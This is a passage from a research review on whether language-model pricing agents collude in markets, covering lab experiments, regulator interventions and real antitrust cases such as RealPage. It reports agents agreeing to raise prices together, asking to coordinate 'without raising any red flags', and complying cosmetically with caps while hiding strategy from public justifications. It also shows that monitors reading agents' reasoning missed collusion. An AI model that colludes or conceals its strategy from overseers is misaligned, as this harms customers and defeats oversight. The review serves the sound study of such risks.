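
| Condition | Average price, profit prompt | Price index, profit prompt | Runs above the competitive price, profit prompt | Average price, undercutting prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | $1.73 | 0.57 | 7 of 7 | $1.40 |
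| Warning | $1.58 | 0.24 | 6 of 7 | $1.45 |
| Hidden damages | $1.51 | 0.08 | 3 of 7 | $1.43 |
| Random third seller | $1.33 | −0.37 | 0 of 7 | $1.29 |

The warning removed more than half of the markup, and the hidden damages removed most of it. Garra searched the agents' plans for words such as "penalty" and "fine" and found no clear sign that the agents had noticed a regulator. They apparently learned from their results that high prices earned them little. Enforcement theory predicts this, because damages that grow with the overcharge reduce the profit from colluding.

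The samples are small, and Garra's significance tests compare the two prompts within each condition, not the conditions with each other. The interventions were also in place while prices were forming, so the results show how to prevent high prices, not how to break up an existing cartel. An authority would find it hard to impose the same damages, because calculating them requires knowing the competitive price. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* points out that in real markets nobody knows the demand function needed to calculate that price.

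Fines set by a language model had much less effect in that paper's own experiments. When a copy of the sellers' model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, acted as a warden and fined them, the average price fell only from $1.67 to $1.64, well within the margin of error. The warden had to judge which prices were too high, whereas Garra's program started from the right answer.

Garra's random third seller lowered prices, while Cahyono's new sellers raised them, probably because Garra's started around the competitive price and Cahyono's started near the ceiling. Garra also added a seller instead of replacing one, which lowers prices even without collusion. Because the random seller had no profits to protect, the test doesn't show whether a new language-model agent would compete or collude if given the choice.

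### Three models under the same supervisor

Oversight can also act on each price directly. Anto and Vazquez added a regulator to a repeated pricing duopoly in *Oversight is Not Compliance* (2026). The regulator only kept a record under passive logging. An agent had one chance to change its price under revision, and the regulator could block the price under a hard veto.

Anto and Vazquez estimate that the veto had an effect of −0.89 on their index of supracompetitive pricing, and revision an effect of −0.46. The veto looks about twice as strong, but the best intervention depended on the model.

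| Model | Effect on price | How the agent's notes described the price cap |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | The veto brought it to the competitive level | As something it had discovered about the market |
| DeepSeek-Chat V3 | Revision pushed it below the competitive level | As a target to overshoot |
| GPT-5.4 mini | It stayed above the competitive level under all three interventions | As a wall to stay just under |

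The third row shows how an agent can obey a rule and still charge too much. If a regulator sets a cap somewhat above the competitive price to allow for error, an agent that prices a cent below the cap complies, but customers overpay by nearly the full margin. Effective oversight could also stop working if a firm switched providers, even if it changed nothing else.

Anto and Vazquez call these descriptions each agent's "theory of the rule". They may be consequences of the agents' pricing rather than causes of it. The agents wrote private notes, publicly justified each price and filled in a flag that asked them to disclose their strategy, but none of these reliably revealed how an agent understood the rule. Sometimes the public justification left out strategic content that was in the notes, which the researchers call cosmetic compliance. In other cases, the notes didn't make the strategy clear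 either. The flag was the clearest of the three.

Oversight also had an uneven effect in Agrawal and colleagues' auction, where pressure for margins almost cancelled that effect. In both experiments, oversight worked only with some combinations of agent, instruction and rule.

### Efficiency, dominance and Portuguese

Fish and colleagues changed prices substantially by changing a few phrases in a prompt. Jain and Kiran (2025), in *Is the Next Antitrust Problem the Prompt to an AI Agent?*, report a similar effect in a Cournot market where two firms running on Google's Gemini each chose how much to make of two products. The competitive prompt had instructions to outperform the rival, "dominate the market" and use aggressive tactics. The efficiency prompt had instructions to make efficient decisions and balance supply and demand. With the efficiency prompt, each firm was making a different single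 product after two rounds, while with the competitive prompt the firms specialised only partly, after five rounds.

Jain and Kiran suggest that talk of efficiency makes dividing the market look like the obvious solution. They point out that real companies are more likely to write "optimize inventory" than "collude with competitors", and recommend that firms disclose their prompts and test several wordings before using an agent.

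The recommendation is reasonable, but the experiment supports it only weakly. The opinion article describes one ten-round trial of each prompt and gives no prices, profits or costs. If each firm had a cost advantage in one product, as in some of Lin and colleagues' markets, ordinary efficiency would explain part of the split. The two prompts also set different goals. A firm told to "capture market share" has more reason to stay in both products than one told to balance supply and demand, so the agents may simply have been following instructions.

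Neves and Bussmann, who work at Brazil's competition authority, gave sellers the same instructions in English and Portuguese. They ran a two-seller market with Gemini 2.0 Flash in both languages and with Sabiá-3, a Brazilian model, in Portuguese. Each unit cost the seller $2, the competitive price was $6 and the monopoly price was $8. In some runs, the prompt encouraged the sellers to explore prices actively, and in some of those the sellers could also talk before setting prices. Each cell gives the two sellers' median prices, followed by a profit-gain index calculated from their average profits.

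| Condition | Gemini, English | Gemini, Portuguese | Sabiá-3, Portuguese |
|---|---|---|---|
| No talk | $6.80 and $6.20 (−0.06) | $7.10 and $7.00 (0.74) | $7.49 and $7.36 (0.56) |
| No talk, told to explore | $7.30 and $7.30 (0.43) | $8.30 and $8.30 (0.89) | $7.01 and $8.90 (0.28) |
| Talk, told to explore | $6.79 and $6.82 (−0.29) | $4.95 and $5.44 (−1.18) | $7.02 and $7.21 (−0.25) |

Gemini charged more in Portuguese than in English when the sellers could not talk, but when they could, its Portuguese price was lower than both its English price and the competitive price. These results come from the article's table. The article's text says that Portuguese Gemini had the higher prices and profits when the sellers could talk, but the quantities sold support the table. At the table's prices of $4.95 and $5.44, the demand formula gives sales of 954 and 807 units, close to the reported medians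 of 951 and 805.

Neves and Bussmann also write that communication strengthened the agents' emergent behaviour. That may be true of what the agents discussed, but in all three runs where they could talk, they earned less on average than ordinary competitors would have. Sellers who could talk took about 150 rounds to settle above $6, and the averages include those rounds, so later profits may have been higher. The researchers show one representative run per experimental condition, so a second run might reverse any of the differences between languages.

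The conversations are more revealing than the prices. In round 17 of the English run, one Gemini seller asked the other whether it had considered price collusion. The first seller then agreed that "a more subtle approach is preferable" and proposed that both raise prices by 5 to 10 cents. The other accepted, and they discussed how far each could depart from the range. In round 119, one seller declared explicit collusion "off the table". The other said that sharing price information might look like collusion, and asked for a way to coordinate "without raising any red flags". The round 17 agreement was an explicit pact by any ordinary definition. The sellers treated collusion as something to avoid admitting but coordinated anyway, and they gained little profit from it.

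### Does trained caution keep collusion rare?

Developers train language models to avoid helping with conduct that looks illegal, such as price-fixing. This training could explain why only about 2.6% of the emails in Li and colleagues' corpus were collusive. It would also fit GPT-5.5's refusal to join any cartel in Andon Labs' June runs. A direct test would put the same model into a market before and after that training and compare both its messages and its prices. None of the experiments described here does this, so the evidence comes instead from agents that received a warning or an instruction.

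*Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* provides the most direct evidence of this kind. In it, two copies of the small DeepSeek model played Fish and colleagues' pricing game for 300 rounds, starting near the competitive price of $1.47, with 20 runs for each prompt.

| Instruction | Average price | Profit-gain index |
|---|---|---|
| Maximise profit | $1.67 | 0.44 |
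| Maximise profit; your behaviour will be monitored | $1.62 | 0.28 |
| Maximise profit; your thoughts will be monitored | $1.72 | 0.44 |
| Maximise profit and collude | $1.78 | 0.61 |
| Maximise profit and avoid collusion | $1.90 | 0.19 |
| The same, with Wikipedia's definition of a cartel | $2.07 | 0.01 |

Agents told to avoid collusion charged more than agents given no such instruction and, on average, more than agents told to collude. They also earned less. Two sellers who kept their prices at $1.90 would have earned almost the full monopoly profit, so the low profits mean that these agents priced erratically. An authority that looked only at profits would have thought the instruction worked, although customers paid 23 cents more.

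The researchers attribute this to a small model that becomes less rational as its prompt fills up, and report that GPT-5.4 followed the same instructions better. But model size may not be the only cause. An instruction not to collude doesn't specify the competitive price, and the agents couldn't calculate it without the demand formula. An agent trying to comply still has to discover that price, and a weak one may fail. An instruction to minimise the price was easier to follow, and brought the average down to $1.32.

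*Sticky Collusion* cites similar evidence from Cournot markets. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues found that a rule against collusion was unreliable when it appeared only in the prompt but worked when it was enforced. Garra ranked the warning below the hidden damages, which is consistent with this.

The DeepSeek experiments also show that an agent's prices can change without its written reasoning appearing more or less collusive. The researchers identified moments in earlier runs after which profits tended to rise or fall most. They used the model's internal activity at those moments to build a "steering vector", a pattern of numbers that they could add to the model's activity while it was reasoning. Steering in one direction lowered the profit-gain index to 0.01, and steering in the other raised it to 0.78. Another language model, which read the agents' reasoning, estimated the probability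 that they were colluding at between 32% and 34% throughout. The researchers then tried a panel of seven judges, but none of their assessments tracked the change in prices either.

*Faithful yet Collusive* (2026) compared the factors that agents said they considered with the factors that actually drove their prices. GPT-5's stated reasoning closely matched its conduct in markets with three sellers, yet it kept prices above the competitive level with both two and three sellers. Searching an agent's reasoning for admissions of collusion can miss it, because the agent can truthfully report that it watches its rivals and protects its margin without ever mentioning collusion.

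Agents that refuse to collude don't send the messages needed to organise a pact. This may be enough to keep prices down in larger markets, where sellers that don't communicate often fail to coordinate. But one refusal is weak evidence that an agent will refuse again. In the vending simulation, Claude Opus 5 proposed price floors even though it had recognised the legal problem, and it often broke its truces. If such agents rarely formed lasting cartels, the temptation to undercut would explain this more than respect for the law.

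Fish and colleagues suggest that training could instead make a model better at keeping prices high, since court cases and research papers on cartels explain how sellers do it. They describe this as a plausible risk but don't test it. The same documents could teach a model both to avoid the word "collusion" and to recognise when a price war would be a mistake.

Perfect obedience to antitrust law would not prevent most tacit collusion. Claude Fable 5, for example, refused a pact but planned to match its competitors' prices, as a lawyer might have advised a human manager to do.

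## Evidence from real markets

Three general searches of news and the web, covering the period to late 2026, found no documented case of language-model agents colluding in a live market and no enforcement action over such collusion. Three searches could have missed a case, but the law firm Bristows doesn't mention one either in its 2026 survey of AI agents and competition law.

In the cases that Bristows describes, either people made the agreement or rivals relied on the same data service. Two online poster sellers, Trod and GB eye, agreed not to undercut each other on Amazon Marketplace and used pricing software to carry out the agreement. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority fined Trod £163,371. In the United States, prosecutors accused David Topkins of agreeing with competitors to use pricing algorithms, and he received a $20,000 fine.

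The case closest to an AI agent comes from Denmark, where the accounting-software company Visma Dinero was testing an AI assistant with selected customers. According to the Danish Competition and Consumer Authority's *Visma Dinero’s AI Assistant Had Potential to Harm Competition in Multiple Markets* (2026), the assistant compared a firm's hourly rate and costs with the averages for other customers in the same trade and region, and could then suggest that the firm raise its prices. The authority raided the company in June 2025, and Dinero switched the features off. The authority concluded that this had avoided any effect on the market, because only test users had access to the features. Its formal notice, *Indskærpelse vedrørende mulig informationsudveksling mellem konkurrenter via Dineros AI-baserede Assistent* (2026), explains that it didn't rule on whether Dinero had broken the law. The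 authority doesn't specify whether the assistant ran on a language model. The assistant was also a single service advising many firms, whereas the experiments had separate agents working for rival sellers.

Open investigations may change this picture. In March 2026 the CMA began investigating whether Hilton, IHG and Marriott had shared sensitive information through a tool operated by the data company CoStar, according to the law firm TLT. Another law firm, Slaughter and May, reports that the European Commission is conducting several investigations into algorithmic pricing.

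### RealPage and the shared pricing service

RealPage sells software that recommends rents to American landlords. In its *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025), the US Department of Justice alleged that RealPage collected confidential data from competing landlords, including new leases, renewal offers and occupancy forecasts, and used it to recommend rents to their rivals. The department also alleged that the software's built-in "guardrails" tended to push rents up, and that landlords discussed pricing strategies at meetings for the software's users.

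A federal judge approved an antitrust settlement between the Justice Department and RealPage in May 2026 (Dixon, 2026, *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*). When RealPage's software recommends a rent, it can now generally use only the landlord's own data and public information. RealPage can train its models on other landlords' data only if the data are at least 12 months old and don't come from active leases. A monitor will check compliance for three years. RealPage denies any wrongdoing.

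Renters also sued, and in October 2026 a judge in Tennessee approved settlements in which 41 property companies will pay a total of $359.9 million, according to Realtid's *Hyresvärdar betalar 3,3 miljarder efter misstänkt algoritmkartell*. The companies deny breaking the law. *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters* (Strupp, 2026) describes the lawsuit as settled, but Realtid reports that it continues against RealPage and the remaining defendants. Realtid is probably right, because the court filing that Strupp quotes dismisses the claims only against "the Settling Defendants".

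In this case, rivals allegedly coordinated through one company that could see their confidential data. Fish and colleagues' agents saw none of their rivals' confidential data, so they would have complied with the settlement's rule on data for setting prices while still charging far more than the competitive price. Restricting the flow of confidential data can therefore stop coordination through a shared service without affecting agents that coordinate by watching public prices.

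Rivals that use the same language model fall between the two. In a speech summarised in Mondaq's *Old Crime, New Code*, Daniel Glad, a senior official in the Justice Department's antitrust division, argued that using a common model could support a price-fixing charge if the competitors understood that their non-public data would help set each other's prices. By that test, two sellers who each buy access to the same model but keep their data separate have not made an agreement.

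### Why the absence of cases is weak evidence

Few markets may yet have rival language-model agents. In its March 2026 research on agents, the CMA described the technology as early-stage, with most uses "relatively bounded and cautious". The French competition authority found that shopping by AI agents was not yet available in France. Reid and colleagues wrote in August that agents were only beginning to interact across organisations. None of the three counted the markets where language-model agents set prices for competing sellers, so the number of opportunities for collusion is unknown.

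Agents' messages and notes are also kept in private company logs. The Danish authority learned about Dinero's assistant because the company had advertised it. In a LinkedIn post, the chief executive gave the example of a Copenhagen carpenter who charged 10% less than average and would be told to consider raising prices. Sellers whose agents quietly match each other's prices have no reason to advertise this and may not know about it. A firm that finds a pact in its logs has a reason not to report it, because the CMA holds businesses responsible for an agent's conduct as it does for an employee's. To counter this, the CMA offers leniency to firms that come forward and rewards of up to £250,000 to informants.

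Prices are easier to observe, but outsiders rarely know the competitive price and can't run the punishment check on real sellers. Even if an authority found tacit collusion, it would often have no offence to prosecute.

The absence of public cases is weak evidence that collusion is rare. Suppose, as an invented example, that language-model agents set prices for rival sellers in 200 markets and collude in 20 of them, and that each case has a 2% chance of becoming public. The chance that none becomes public is 0.98²⁰, or about 67%, so an observer would probably see no cases even though agents colluded in one market in ten.

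### Project Deal

Language-model agents have traded real goods for different owners in at least one small market. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a week-long classified-ads market among 69 employees at the company's San Francisco office. Claude interviewed each employee about what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices, and how their agent should bargain. The agents, each with a $100 budget, then posted listings, made offers and closed deals on Slack without consulting the employees.

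Anthropic ran four versions of the market in parallel. Claude Opus 4.5 represented everyone in two versions, and in the other two each person had an even chance of getting the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 instead. Only one of the all-Opus versions was real. Its agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, and the employees then met to exchange the goods.

The researchers wanted to know whether agents could represent people in a market and whether a stronger model would get better deals. On average, Opus sold the same item for $2.68 more than Haiku did and bought it for $2.45 less, in a market where the median price was only $12. Instructions to bargain aggressively had no statistically significant effect after the researchers adjusted for those sellers' higher asking prices. The researchers didn't report measuring collusion, and they note that they didn't make the market "especially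 competitive or adversarial".

Most of the 186 deals offered little chance to collude. The goods included a snowboard, a broken folding bike and 19 ping-pong balls. Few or no other sellers offer a close substitute for such items, so the owner usually has nobody to fix prices with. Once the item is sold, the owner has no next round in which to reward a partner or punish a cheat. When only one buyer is interested, there is also no clear competitive price, because any price both sides accept is an ordinary bargain, as in the PACT games.

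Buyers had a better opportunity to collude, because several who wanted the same item could have agreed that all but one would stay out, perhaps in return for money or goods, much as students did in Agranov and Yariv's auctions. In at least one case in Project Deal, buyers competed instead. Several of them bid up a lab-grown ruby from $60, and it sold for $65. Anthropic could look for agreements among buyers in the logs of all four versions, which contain 782 completed deals.

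The participants' ratings also suggest that complaints are a poor way to find overcharging. People gave deals by Haiku and Opus nearly identical fairness ratings, although Haiku got worse prices. Customers of a cartel that added a few dollars to each purchase might not notice either.

### German petrol stations

The best field evidence concerns older pricing software. The research review in the CMA's *AI and collusion* (2026) cites two studies of algorithmic collusion in real markets, one of online retail and one of petrol stations. Neither is about language-model agents. The petrol study, *Algorithmic pricing and competition* by Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), used the detailed prices that German stations must report, and covered the period when pricing software became widely available there.

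The researchers had no list of the stations that bought the software, so they inferred adoption from behaviour. They looked for abrupt, lasting shifts in how often a station changed its price, by how much, and how quickly it responded to rivals. If several of these shifted at about the same time, they treated the station as an adopter.

The study used adoption across a station's brand to predict whether the station itself would adopt the software. A decision at a brand's headquarters makes adoption more likely at all its stations, whatever is happening in any one town. Simply comparing adopters with other stations could mislead, because a station might buy the software when its margins were about to change for some other reason.

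Stations with no local competitor did not earn higher margins after adopting the pricing software. In areas with two stations, margins stayed about the same if only one adopted it and rose if both did. This counts against the idea that the software simply sets better prices, because stations without competitors should have benefited too. The increase also took about a year to appear, which is consistent with the programs gradually learning not to undercut each other.

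The study doesn't show how the programs kept margins high. They may have punished price cuts, or responded so quickly that a cut no longer won many customers. Or each firm may have misjudged demand, as in Baek and colleagues' model. Stations may also have bought software from the same supplier, in which case part of the effect could come from a shared service. The researchers inferred which stations had adopted the software, so they will have misclassified some, which would normally make the estimated effect smaller than the true one.

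Petrol is an easy product for sellers to coordinate on because the goods are nearly identical, prices are public and each station has few nearby rivals. The results are a reason for concern about language-model agents in similar markets, but they don't show how often those agents would collude. They also don't show how often petrol stations collude, because an average rise in margins could come from a few markets or many.

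The timing seen in experiments is also hard to apply to real markets. A seller that changes its price five times a day makes about 1,800 changes a year. GPT-4 agents reached high prices in far fewer rounds than that, but o3-mini's prices fell to the competitive level after several hundred rounds. A month-long field study could therefore miss slow learning in one market and mistake temporarily high prices for collusion in another.

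### What a real base rate would require

Researchers would first need a list of markets in which at least two competing sellers use language-model agents. They would have to sample it at random, before knowing which markets have high prices, because a sample drawn from complaints or court cases would make collusion look more common than it is. For each agent, they would record the model, the instructions and the dates of use, since all three can affect the result. Authorities may need similar information, because the OECD expects them to examine how firms design and oversee such systems instead of relying only on evidence of intent.

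To count explicit pacts, researchers would need complete conversations between rival agents, including proposals that agents refused or didn't answer. People would have to label enough messages to measure the errors of any automated classifier. The records could exist, because Bristows advises companies to document prompts, data inputs and model changes, and Glad expects pricing software to leave prosecutors a longer trail of logs and timestamps. Getting access to them is harder. One model is the RealPage settlement, which lets the government inspect the company's documents and interview its employees.

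Detecting tacit collusion requires data on prices, sales and costs from before and after each seller adopted an agent. Researchers can follow the German study and, instead of calculating a competitive price, compare markets where no seller, one seller or every seller has adopted an agent, using sellers with no competitors as a check. They could also approximate the punishment check in individual markets by studying how rivals respond to price cuts made for unrelated reasons, such as clearing old stock. A company could produce cleaner evidence by offering brief discounts on randomly chosen days.

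The team would then report separately how many markets had a proposed pact, how many had an accepted one, and how many had prices that stayed high, along with how many months the high prices lasted. If sellers colluded in 5% of markets, the team would have to examine 59 markets for a 95% chance of finding at least one case. Estimating the rate to within two percentage points would take about 460 markets, which may be more than exist at this stage of deployment.
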